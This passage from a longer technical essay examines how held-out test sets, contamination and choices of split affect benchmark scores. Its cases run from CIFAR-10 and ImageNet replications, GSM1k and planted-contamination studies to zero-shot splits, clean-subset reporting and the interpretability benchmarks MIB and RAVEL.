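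Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance explains at most one point of the drop there. The most recent models lost the least, which is evidence against adaptive overfitting, because they came after the most tuning and should have lost the most from it. On CIFAR-10 the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The ranking hardly changed, and each extra point on the original test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. These results don't rule out adaptive overfitting that lowers every model's score by about the same amount.

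The remaining possible explanation was distribution shift. The team had recorded what fraction of paid workers picked each ImageNet image as an example of its category, and they used different cut-offs for this fraction to build three test sets of correctly labeled images from the same pool. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the images that workers picked most often, 3.2 points lower on images that at least 70% of workers picked, and 11.8 points lower on a set meant to match the original frequencies.

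Even the matched set may have been harder than the original test. Only about ten workers judged each image, so some images reached the required frequency by luck and were harder than their measured frequencies suggested. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) measured the frequencies again, corrected for statistical bias in the matching, and could then account for all but 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from how the new test was built. The rebuilt tests are still good evidence that the rankings were sound, but much weaker evidence that the old scores were inflated.

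Contamination is a further worry with language models. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested for it with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems modelled on GSM8K, a public benchmark of school mathematics. Human writers looked at GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with the same number of steps. The team then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched too.

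"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" checked for distribution shift between GSM8K and its new problems more thoroughly than most studies do. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 of the new ones. Two language models whose training data predates GSM8K scored about the same on both sets.

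Some models nonetheless did up to 8% worse on GSM1k, and several families, notably Phi and Mistral, did worse at almost every size. At 80% accuracy, a score on 1,205 problems has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so chance would not explain the largest drops. The leading models of mid-2024 showed little or no drop. Even the overfitted models could do some of the mathematics. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6% but solved over half of the new problems.

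Contamination explains only part of these drops. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the most overfitted models gave that text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models barely overfitted, although they gave it a high probability and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collect training data similar to the benchmark, or choose between versions of a model by their benchmark scores, and a search for copied test questions would detect neither practice.

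### Planting test items in the training data

In a more direct experiment, researchers put test items into the training data in known numbers and keep other items out. The test stays the same and only the exposure changes. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes such a design with questions from seven benchmarks. The researchers held out 10,000 questions and inserted the rest, with their answers, into a model's pretraining data, the general text from which it first learns:

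| Questions | Copies of each |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 |
| 8,000 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 12 |
| 2,000 | 36 |
| 2,000 | 144 |

The effect on accuracy grew with the number of copies. It could also fade as training continued on other text, confirming a result from an earlier planting experiment, *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). Estimating how much a test item raised the score therefore requires knowing how many copies were in the training data and when they appeared during training, not just whether the item was there.

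*Hubble* (2025) compares pairs of language models, one trained with planted text that includes benchmark questions and one trained without it. In training on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), a single copy of a question was enough to raise accuracy on three of the benchmarks. The models mostly did not improve on unseen questions from the same benchmarks. They made small gains on one benchmark and in some settings of another, and got worse on a few. When the researchers planted paraphrases of questions, the model failed to answer the originals.

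Those benchmarks are mostly multiple choice. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark that requires written solutions. They trained dozens of small models from scratch on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of its 5,000-problem test set. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed near those of models trained without the test set, but at around 100 copies they jumped to near the maximum. When the team reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to those of models trained without the test set, so the improvement came from memorising the exact text.

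Schaeffer and colleagues trained their models further on MATH's training split. Models previously trained on fewer than ten copies of the test set then predicted the test solutions better, while those trained on more copies predicted them worse. On problems with changed numbers, however, the extra training helped in 14 of 17 cases. The contaminated models were learning some mathematics while forgetting memorised answers, and the forgetting had the larger effect on the original test, so a developer who saw only that score would have judged the extra training harmful.

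The largest of these models had 344 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The clean models solved almost none of the problems, so nearly every correct answer was memorised. Memorisation would be harder to separate from ability in a large model that can do much of the mathematics without having seen the answers, and the threshold of 100 copies may not apply to such a model.

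Rewording the test and comparing exposed questions with unexposed ones from the same benchmark may both be unreliable checks for contamination. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) finished Olmo 3 and Qwen models on items with the same content as test questions but different wording. Scores also rose on held-out questions from the same benchmark, though not on related benchmarks. Training on items that only covered similar topics gave no such gain. At realistic rates of contamination, the reworded items could raise held-out scores about as much as exact copies did.

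This seems to conflict with *Hubble*, where scores on unseen questions barely rose. The stage of training may explain the difference. *Hubble* inserted its items during pretraining, and hypothesizes that a handful of examples at that stage is too few to teach a model the task. If the fine-tuning result holds more widely, exposure to some questions also raises scores on the unexposed ones, so the difference between the two groups will understate the effect of exposure.

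Rewording has the same limitation. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an audit that compares a model's accuracy on the public wording of test items with its accuracy on fresh wordings. To validate it, the researchers planted items in models from two families. Planting the public wording raised the public-wording advantage in one family but not the other, and planting fresh wordings raised it in neither. They caution that any detector based on paraphrases measures only contamination tied to the wording. A model that has learned the content of the questions will do well on both wordings and appear uncontaminated.

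Test items can also be planted deliberately to help correct a contaminated score. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes that developers add known numbers of test items to the training data, use them to learn how memorisation affects the model's answers, and estimate what the model would have scored without contamination. The researchers simulated this with the *Hubble* models, using tests of 500 questions of which 30% were contaminated, and compared the corrected scores with those of a matching model trained without the contamination. Which correction worked best depended on how well they could predict memorisation and correctness for each item. The method requires the developer's cooperation before training starts, so it can't correct a score that a company has already published.

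A private test set avoids exact copies of its questions in the training data, but *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues that this removes only one cause of inflated scores. The software that runs and grades the test also affects the result. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used grading program marked about 30% of MATH's reference solutions as wrong, an error that changing the split would not have fixed.

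### A held-out split from the same generator

Even when a program generates new test examples, as in CoinRun, they can fail to test what the researcher cares about. *Beyond Accuracy* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) uses TinySQL, a dataset of English requests and the matching database queries. To write a query, a model needs the names of a table and a column, which the database's schema lists. The requests use synonyms for those names. For example, "Pull up url from safekeeping copy" asks for the column "website" in the table "backup".

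One experiment compared two copies of a small language model, one trained with the schema in every example and one trained without it. Each copy was tested on the held-out split both with and without the schema.

| Schema in training | Schema in test | Field names correct | Whole query correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 93.5% | 72.1% |
| No | Yes | 83.6% | 10.4% |
| Yes | No | 40.4% | 0.0% |
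| Yes | Yes | 99.1% | 94.0% |

The model without access to a schema got 93.5% of table and column names right on requests it had not trained on. It could not look the names up, so it must have relied on regularities in the data. Presumably the generator used the same synonyms in both splits, and the model learned that "url" usually means "website". That would not help on a real database, where the column might be called "link" or "address". The restaurant classifier that memorised templates scored 100% on its held-out split for the same reason.

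The stricter measure, accuracy on whole queries, was less misleading. On it, the model trained without schemas was 22 points behind the model trained with them, compared with under 6 points on field names. Habibi and colleagues propose looking inside the model instead. They change one word of the schema and see whether the model's preferred answer shifts. They also check whether restoring the original activations in a single layer, the same one for every example, shifts the answer back. The model trained with schemas passed in 76% of 100 cases and the model trained without them in 59%. That 17-point gap is smaller than the one on whole queries, and 59% is a high pass rate for a model trained without schemas.

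A better split might have been enough. The researchers could have held out whole pairs of synonyms, as one would hold out whole templates, or paired each request with two schemas that use different names for the same column. A model that ignores the schema gives the same answer both times, so it can't get both right.

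## Re-scoring published test sets by what the model had already seen

Planting test items in the training data requires control over training. Researchers studying a finished system can instead keep the published test set and the system's answers, group the test items by the system's prior exposure to them, and score each group separately. This sometimes shows that a held-out test set mixes familiar and new items, so its single score has the same weakness as a pooled score.

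### Repeated questions

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, re-scored systems that answer factual questions without being given a document that contains the answer. The datasets were Natural Questions and WebQuestions, which consist of search-engine queries, and TriviaQA, which comes from trivia websites. The standard splits were random, and no test question appeared word for word in the training set.

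A program could check whether the answer to a test question was also the answer to some training question. Repeated questions were harder to find, because software misses some paraphrases and wrongly matches questions that differ in meaning. Three annotators therefore checked 1,000 random questions from each test set. For each one, they read up to 50 training questions with similar answers and looked for one with the same meaning.

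| Dataset | Question also in training | Answer also in training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 71.7% |
| Natural Questions | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| WebQuestions | 27.5% | 57.9% |

In a sample of 100 repeated questions, 81 differed from a training question by only a word or two. For example, the Natural Questions test set contains "who plays max voice in a goofy movie", and its training split has "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

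Lewis and colleagues then collected the answers that published systems had given, trained a BART model of their own, and scored each group of questions. These are some of the results for Natural Questions, as percentages of answers that exactly match a reference answer:

| System | Overall | Question repeats | Only the answer repeats | Neither repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
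| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest-neighbour lookup | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

FiD retrieves 100 Wikipedia documents for each question and writes an answer from them. T5-11B and BART are language models that answer from their parameters alone. The lookup finds the most similar training question and returns its answer, so it can only give answers from the training split.

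The lookup has a higher overall score than BART. Its 0.2-point lead on 3,610 questions could easily be due to chance, but its lead on TriviaQA, 28.9 to 26.7, is unlikely to be. On WebQuestions, BART leads by one point. The group scores show why the two are so close. Much like the lookup, BART gets most of the repeated questions right and almost none of the questions with new answers.

Repeated questions make up about a third of the test set and contribute roughly 22 of BART's 26.5 points and 23 of FiD's 51.4. The two systems are less than 4 points apart on these questions, a difference that could be chance because the sample has only about 325 of them. On questions with new answers, they are 34 points apart. T5-11B has the highest score on repeated questions but gets fewer than one in ten right when neither the question nor the answer repeats.

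Some of BART's 67-point drop between repeated questions and those with new answers may reflect difficulty rather than memorisation, because the repeated questions may be easier. People often ask about popular subjects, and Lewis and colleagues expect common answers, such as countries and public figures, to be rarer among the questions with new answers. A system not trained on the training split would show how much easier the repeated questions are, but the comparison doesn't include one. FiD's 37-point drop gives a rough idea. Even if difficulty explained all of it, BART's drop would still be 30 points larger.

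In *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021) provide evidence that depends less on difficulty, by examining BART's outputs. On WebQuestions, 88.5% of its outputs were answers from the training split, although only 59.3% of the reference answers were. Of its 609 correct outputs, 604 were training answers, and the other five combined words from training answers and the question. They also tested BART on SQuAD, where only about 1% of test questions repeat a training question. It scored 1.5%, compared with 23% to 30% on the other three datasets. This comparison is harder to interpret, because SQuAD questions normally come with a passage and are probably harder without one.

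### Seen and unseen classes

In some fields, researchers build benchmarks with separate groups for what the model did and did not see in training, and they routinely report both scores. In zero-shot recognition, for example, a system must identify classes for which it has had no labeled images. It might identify a zebra from a list of attributes such as stripes and hooves. The "seen" score comes from new photographs of classes that were in the training data, so it is not a training score. The "unseen" score comes from photographs of classes that were absent from that data.

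Early tests used only photographs of unseen classes and allowed only unseen classes as answers. Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*, allowed all the classes as answers, because a system in use would not know in advance whether a photograph showed a seen or an unseen class. On a dataset of 40 seen and 10 unseen animals, the best method's accuracy on unseen animals fell from 73.4% to 0.4% because the method assigned nearly all of them to seen classes. Its accuracy on seen animals stayed at 81.0%. Chao and colleagues did not report a single accuracy for both groups because an average could mislead when the two scores were so unbalanced.

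*Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), a large comparison of such methods, combines the two scores with a harmonic mean. If s is the accuracy on seen classes and u the accuracy on unseen ones, then

H = 2·s·u/(s + u)

The result is zero if either score is zero. Three of the methods on another animal dataset show how much the choice of average can matter:

| Method | Seen | Unseen | Plain average | Harmonic mean |
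|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynC | 90.5% | 10.0% | 50.3% | 18.0% |
| ALE | 81.8% | 14.0% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| DeViSE | 74.7% | 17.1% | 45.9% | 27.8% |

The plain average and the harmonic mean rank the three methods in opposite orders.

The same formula, the harmonic mean, can combine a training score with a held-out score. Method A, with 95% on the training split and 50% on the held-out split, gets 2 × 95 × 50/145, or 65.5%. Method B, with 85% and 80%, gets 82.4%. Even a perfect training score would raise A only to 66.7% if its held-out score stayed at 50%. At A's current scores, an extra held-out point adds about 0.86 points to the harmonic mean, while an extra training point adds about 0.24.

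The harmonic mean makes more sense for seen and unseen classes than for training and held-out examples. People who use a recognition system care about its scores on both kinds of class because they will give it new photographs of both, but they don't need it to label its training examples again.

*Zero-Shot Learning* also found that some "unseen" test classes had been used to train part of the systems. The methods used image features from a network that other researchers had already trained on 1,000 ImageNet categories. Six of the ten test animals in the original animal dataset, including the leopard and the giant panda, were among those categories, and every method scored higher on such overlapping classes. On a new split without them, a method called SAE fell from 80.6% to 53.0%, and from first place to ninth of 13. The new test animals may also have been harder to recognise, but changing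 the split made much less difference on a bird dataset where only one of the 50 original test classes had overlapped.

### What the harmonic mean leaves out

Researchers use a similar test for vision-language models such as CLIP, which matches images to short texts like "a photo of a dog". CoOp replaces the hand-written words around the class name with numbers tuned on 16 images per class. To check whether the tuning helps with other classes, *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) divides the classes in each of 11 datasets into two halves, tunes on the "base" half, and scores both halves separately. The paper proposes CoCoOp, which adjusts the prompt to each image.

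| Method | Base classes | New classes | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, hand-written text | 69.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |
| CoOp | 82.7% | 63.2% | 71.7% |
| CoCoOp | 80.5% | 71.7% | 75.8% |

CLIP and CoOp have almost the same harmonic mean, but they suit different users. CoOp is 13 points better on the classes it was tuned for and 11 points worse on the others, so someone who sees only the harmonic mean can't tell which to choose.

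The row for CLIP also helps to separate overfitting from difficulty, because nobody tuned that model on the base classes. CLIP scores 4.9 points higher on the new classes, which suggests that they are easier. CoOp's gap of 19.5 points therefore understates the effect of the tuning, which is 24.4 points when measured against CLIP. CLIP is an imperfect reference, though. *Conditional Prompt Learning* notes that people had tuned CLIP's hand-written texts using all the classes in the test data. CLIP may also have seen captioned pictures of the new classes in its original training, so they may be new only to the tuning.

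The order of averaging can also matter. The harmonic means in the table come from accuracies averaged over the 11 datasets. If we instead compute a harmonic mean for each dataset and average those, CLIP leads CoOp, with 71.6% against 70.8%. Some papers now report improvements of about that size. *MMLoP* (2026) uses the same three columns to compare a long list of methods. *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Marouf, Oublal and colleagues, 2026) reports gains in the average harmonic mean of 0.78 and 0.33 points over an earlier method. Such gains are hard to interpret unless the paper gives the base and new scores and the averaging method.

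Another weakness of the base-to-new test is that the system only has to choose among the classes in the correct half. Hua, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *OpenworldAUC* that for any system there is a worse one with the same harmonic mean that mistakes more base images for new classes. When *Conditional Prompt Learning* allowed every class as an answer, CLIP's accuracy was 65.2%, lower than on either half alone. Accuracy over all the classes penalises this confusion but, like any pooled score, depends on how many images come from each half.

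Hua and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't depend on the mix of base and new images. It is the probability that, given one random image of each kind, the system classifies each correctly within its own half and rates the base image as more likely to be a base image than the new one. Because the measure is a single number, you can't tell from a low value which step went wrong.

Chao and colleagues had instead plotted a curve of seen against unseen accuracy. A system gives each class a score and picks the highest, so subtracting a constant from the scores of all seen classes makes it choose unseen ones more often. Varying the constant traces every trade-off the system can make between the two accuracies, and the area under the curve summarises them. *Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning* (2018) objects to the harmonic mean because it reflects only one point on this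 curve. A method with a low harmonic mean might simply favour seen classes too strongly, which changing the constant could fix.

### Seen and unseen rooms

*ALFRED* (2019) is a benchmark in which an agent follows written instructions for household tasks in simulated homes. Its test set has 1,533 instructions for rooms that appear in the training data and 1,529 for rooms that do not. Researchers still publish scores for the seen rooms, but according to *One Step at a Time* (2022), the leaderboard ranks agents mainly by success in unseen rooms, because models tend to memorise the seen ones.

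*Look Wide and Interpret Twice* (2021) compares three methods on the validation split:

| Method | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Shridhar and colleagues, 2020 | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Singh and colleagues, 2020 | 18.6% | 3.8% |
| *Look Wide and Interpret Twice* | 33.6% | 11.0% |

From the first method to the second, success rose by 15 points in seen rooms but by only 4 in unseen ones. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) reports a much smaller gap a year later, when the best agent succeeded in 40% of seen and 36% of unseen cases. By then, leading agents built a map of each room before acting, and some used planning software to help them generalise to new rooms. Both scores were still far below the human score of 91%, measured on a sample of 100 instructions in unseen rooms.

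The remaining 4-point gap is hard to interpret. With about 1,500 independent instructions in each group, its standard error would be 1.8 points. But ALFRED has roughly three instructions per demonstration and only 120 rooms in all. A claim about new rooms is therefore based on far fewer independent units, and the real uncertainty is larger.

The size of the gap also depends on the task. The original *ALFRED* paper found that navigating and picking up objects were harder in unseen rooms, while a simple model completed heating and cooling steps about 90% of the time because these steps depend little on the particular object. Researchers still use the split, and *Machine Intelligence that Understands Visual and Linguistic Information and Interacts with Humans* (2026) follows it for both validation and test results.

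### Clean subsets in language-model reports

ALFRED's creators knew which rooms they had put in the training split, but developers of large language models have to search an enormous body of text to find which test questions the model had seen. Errors in that search put questions in the wrong group. In 2020, OpenAI's report on GPT-3 compared scores on full test sets with scores on a "clean" subset, the examples that shared no long sequence of words with the training data. Developers have used versions of this comparison ever since.

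*HRM-Text* (2026), which describes a small language model, adapts a method from Meta's Llama models. Its developers look for sequences of 13 tokens that appear in both a test question and the training data, and calculate what fraction of the question's tokens these sequences cover. A question is "clean" if the fraction is below 20% and "dirty" if it is at least 80%. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the results were:

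| Questions | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (under 20% matched) | 5,904 | 81.1% |
| Not clean (20% or more) | 3,632 | 84.2% |
| Dirty (80% or more) | 2,960 | 85.5% |
| All | 9,536 | 82.3% |

The model scored 3.1 points higher on the questions that were not clean than on the clean ones, but its overall score is only 1.2 points above its clean score because the questions that were not clean make up 38% of the total, and 38% of 3.1 is 1.2. Developers who compare the original score with a cleaned one without stating how many questions they removed can therefore make a large effect look small. *IronLLM* (2026) reports that the two scores differ by no more than 2.5 points on most benchmarks, and concludes that contamination had a limited impact. That is a fair conclusion about the headline scores, but if only 10% of a benchmark's questions had been contaminated, a 2.5-point drop after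 cleaning would mean that the model did 25 points better on those questions than on the rest.

Several *IronLLM* scores rose slightly after cleaning, perhaps because the removed questions were harder. Since the removed and remaining questions can differ in difficulty, a small difference in scores does not prove that exposure had no effect.

*HRM-Text* counts contamination as significant only if all four overlapping groups (clean, not clean, dirty and not dirty) differ from the average by more than two standard errors. DROP was the only benchmark that met this condition, and it has thousands of questions in each group. On a benchmark with 100 dirty questions and scores around 80%, the standard error for that group would be about 4 points, so the test would usually miss an advantage of 5 points.

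The result for DROP also depended on sequence length. It was significant with 13 tokens but not with 20. Longer sequences miss more altered copies, while shorter ones flag more questions that merely share a common phrase. Neither length would suit the datasets that Lewis and colleagues studied. The question about *A Goofy Movie* has eight words, too few for a 13-word match even if an exact copy were in training. A search for whole copied questions would have found no overlap in datasets where about 30% of test questions had a paraphrase in training.

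The result also depends on which text the researchers search. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a tool for searching very large text collections, found the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K very clean in two older collections, but found 5.5% of its questions dirty in a web crawl from January 2025. An outsider who searches an old collection may therefore label a question clean when a newer model has trained on it.

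Missing seen questions or wrongly flagging unseen ones makes the two groups more alike. Suppose a model has seen 200 of a test's 1,000 questions. It gets 90% of those right and 70% of the others, so its overall score is 74%, which is 4 points too high. A search finds only 100 of the 200 seen questions and wrongly flags 100 unseen ones.

| Questions | Perfect search | Search with errors |
|---|---|---|
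| Labeled clean | 70% | 72.5% |
| Labeled dirty | 90% | 80% |
| Gap | 20 points | 7.5 points |
| Apparent inflation of the overall score | 4 points | 1.5 points |

A developer who relied on this search would report that contamination had raised the score by 1.5 points, less than half the true figure. Spiesberger and colleagues found that paraphrases sometimes help a model as much as exact copies do, and the bias is worse if the missed questions are paraphrases of this kind.

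Sorting questions by whether a model has seen them can't help when it has seen the whole test. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on three copies of six entire benchmarks and 10,000 other examples. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for a version fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples. No clean questions remained for comparison, so an evaluator without the clean version would have had to write new ones, as Zhang and colleagues did for GSM1k.

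## What interpretability benchmarks hold out and which scores they publish

Interpretability benchmarks score an explanation of a model that normally stays fixed, whereas the benchmarks described so far score a model fitted to examples. The explanation can be a probe, a circuit, or a feature dictionary fitted to a large body of text that breaks each activation down into many simpler features. It can also be a written account of the rule the model follows, which a person or another language model writes after studying some inputs and outputs.

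*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the scope and standards of interpretability research as still evolving. Interpretability benchmarks differ in what they hold out.

### The four splits of MIB

*MIB* has one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a model stores an intermediate value, such as the digit carried in an addition. Entrants search on the training split and tune their settings on the validation split. They can download the public test set, which is meant for trying out new methods quickly. To get a score on the private test set, they must upload their circuits, or their featurizers and the positions where they apply, and the operator runs the test.

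| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Multiple choice about colours | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| School science, easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| School science, hard | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |

In the indirect-object task, the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The private sentences use names and objects that do not appear in the public training or test sets. An appendix describes a stricter rule, under which each of the four splits has its own templates, names, objects and places.

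The paper gives no such rule for arithmetic, though it describes six wordings for each pair of numbers. If the split doesn't keep each pair's wordings together, nearly every test sum also appears in the training split in another wording, much like the templated restaurant reviews.

The multiple-choice task has only 50 private questions, so the 95% interval is about ±14 points for a score of 50% and about ±8 for a score of 90%. Each question comes in several altered versions, but these don't add independent items. The number of indirect-object test sentences is unclear, because the paper's list of splits gives 1,000 per test set while its text describes 10,000 per split. With 10,000 sentences, the standard error would be about a third as large as with 1,000.

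### Scoring a circuit

*MIB* pairs every example with a fixed counterfactual, an altered version of the same input. If the right answer to a multiple-choice question is D, for example, the counterfactual might move that answer to C. To test a circuit, *MIB* runs the model on the original question but replaces the activation of every component outside the circuit with its activation on the counterfactual. If those components don't matter for the task, the model should still answer D.

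The score uses a quantity m, which measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the counterfactual one. It is a difference between logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words. Faithfulness is then

f = (m(C) − m(∅))/(m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. Suppose the full model prefers D by 4 logits, the model with everything replaced prefers C by 4, and the circuit prefers D by 2. Then f is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 0.75, so the circuit recovers three quarters of the full model's preference. The value depends on the examples used to compute it, so every circuit has a training faithfulness and a held-out faithfulness.

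A larger circuit usually has higher faithfulness, so the benchmark requires circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections. It plots faithfulness (f) against size, adds the full model at f = 1, and computes two areas. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, where higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, where zero is best. CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that work against the right answer.

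Under this definition, a method whose circuits recover nothing at any size up to 50% still scores 0.25, because the only area under its curve is the triangle between 50% and the full model (½ × 0.5 × 1). In the benchmark's own tests, random circuits scored between 0.25 and 0.32.

These are the CPR scores on Llama-3.1 8B for the strongest baseline, EAP-IG-inputs, which uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters.

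| Task | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 2.08 | 2.04 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Multiple choice about colours | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| School science, easy | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| School science, hard | 0.98 | 0.31 |

Most of the scores agree closely, but on the hard science questions the method's score falls almost to that of random circuits. Three related methods that scored between 0.63 and 0.82 on the public questions also fell, to between 0.26 and 0.31. A drop this large and consistent is unlikely to be chance with 586 questions in each set. However, the CMD score of EAP-IG-inputs was 0.22 on both sets. The two measures can disagree because the researchers built separate circuits for each, ranking connections by how much they help for CPR and by the size of their effect for CMD.

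The paper doesn't explain the drop or publish training scores, which might help explain it. Training scores of about 1 for the same circuits would make the private result the outlier, while scores of about 0.3 would make the public result look wrong.

A training score would also make the indirect-object result more informative. If the stricter rule in the appendix is correct, neither the public nor the private test set contains names used to find the circuit, so their similar scores don't show whether it works as well on new names as on familiar ones. This is worth checking because explanations have failed on unseen names in other experiments.

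### Scoring a stored value

In the second track, researchers propose an algorithm for the task and look for activations that serve as one of its variables. For addition, the algorithm carries a 1 when the units add up to more than 9. The carried digit is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47. If a researcher has found where the model stores this digit, copying the stored value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

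The best method overall was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a set of directions in the activations by training on swaps. Its IIA for the carried digit in Llama-3.1 was 54% on average across layers and 65% in the best layer. Half the pairs behind these figures match a sum with a random other sum, and half match it with a sum that has the same tens digits but a different carried digit. DAS appeared to find the carried digit in the middle layers when tested on the second kind alone, but it failed completely on random pairs. *MIB* explains that when the tens digits stay the same, the tens digit of the answer changes whenever the carried digit does, so DAS had probably found part of the answer. Readers can't see the failure on random pairs from the combined figure, and they couldn't see it from a held-out split containing only the second kind of pair.

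The best-layer score for the colour questions is the maximum over dozens of layers, and the researchers don't report which split they used to choose the layer. With 50 questions and 32 layers, the upper bound on the average inflation from picking the best layer is 19 points. The actual inflation is probably much smaller, because neighbouring layers behave alike.

The best layer's score can also be trivial. In Llama-3.1, swapping the entire activation, without a featurizer, scored 100% for the answer letter in the best layer and 77% on average across layers. The 100% was guaranteed because the model produces its answer in the last layer at the last position.

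The researchers discarded examples that the model answered incorrectly before computing any of these scores. Llama-3.1 correctly answered 66.5% of the questions about cities, another of the track's tasks, so its IIA on that task covers about two thirds of them.

### What the shared task published

The BlackboxNLP 2025 competition used the same data. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and one team entered two for finding stored values. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* labels its circuit results as private test scores and gives no training, validation or public test scores beside them.

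The baseline scores in those tables match the public test scores that *MIB* had published, not its private ones. Either the labels are wrong, or the tables compare private scores for the entries with public scores for the baselines. This matters when an entry's lead over a baseline is small. The table below shows CPR scores for one entry and for EAP-IG-inputs.

| Task and model | Entry | Baseline as printed (public) | Baseline on private test |
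|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small | 1.89 | 1.85 | 1.89 |
| Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | 1.71 | 1.63 | 1.73 |
| Indirect objects, Llama-3.1 | 2.39 | 2.08 | 2.04 |
| Colours, Llama-3.1 | 1.22 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

If the entry's scores are private, its lead on the first two rows disappears, while its larger leads on the other two remain.

A training column would also help explain why the entry did well, which readers can't tell from test scores alone. Its creators resampled the training data repeatedly and dropped connections whose estimated effect was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The organisers suggest that this may act as regularisation, which discourages a method from fitting chance features of its training examples and usually narrows the gap between training and held-out scores. If the entry's training score rose as much as its test score, the entry would instead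 simply be better at finding circuits.

The results for stored values aren't labeled by split. Both entries added non-linear functions to DAS, and on Llama-3.1 they raised the average IIA for a city's country from 58% to 70%. But *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* warns that such flexible featurizers may locate almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have. A held-out split doesn't remove this worry, because a featurizer that has learned to compute the variable itself will also do so on new examples.

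*CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of linguistic behaviours, addresses a similar problem with control tasks. In a control task, the method has to learn an arbitrary pairing of inputs and outputs. A method that also does well on the control is flexible enough to fit arbitrary pairings, so its score on the real task deserves less credit. The networks that fitted random labels on CIFAR-10 are an extreme example of this flexibility.

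### Holding out names or templates

The questions about cities come from *RAVEL*, an earlier benchmark by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024). It tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of an entity from the others. If a researcher has found where Llama 2 stores a city's continent, copying that feature from Tokyo into a prompt about Paris should make the model place Paris in Asia but still answer that people in Paris speak French. The benchmark averages the share of swaps that change the intended attribute and the share that leave other attributes unchanged.

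The data cover cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Researchers can split the data in two ways, each with 50% for training, 25% for development and 25% for testing. The Entity setting divides the entities, like the restaurant names in the earlier example, and uses the same prompt templates in every split. The Context setting divides the templates, like the review templates in that example, and uses the same entities in every split. Neither setting tests new entities in new templates.

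| Method | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder, a type of feature dictionary | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Multi-task DAS, which also trains the feature not to affect other attributes, scores highest in both settings. Its lead over DAS is 8.3 points on new templates but only 3.6 on new entities. Multi-task DAS may have overfitted to the training entities, or the held-out entities may be harder for it. Training scores for both settings would help distinguish these explanations, but the main results give only test scores.

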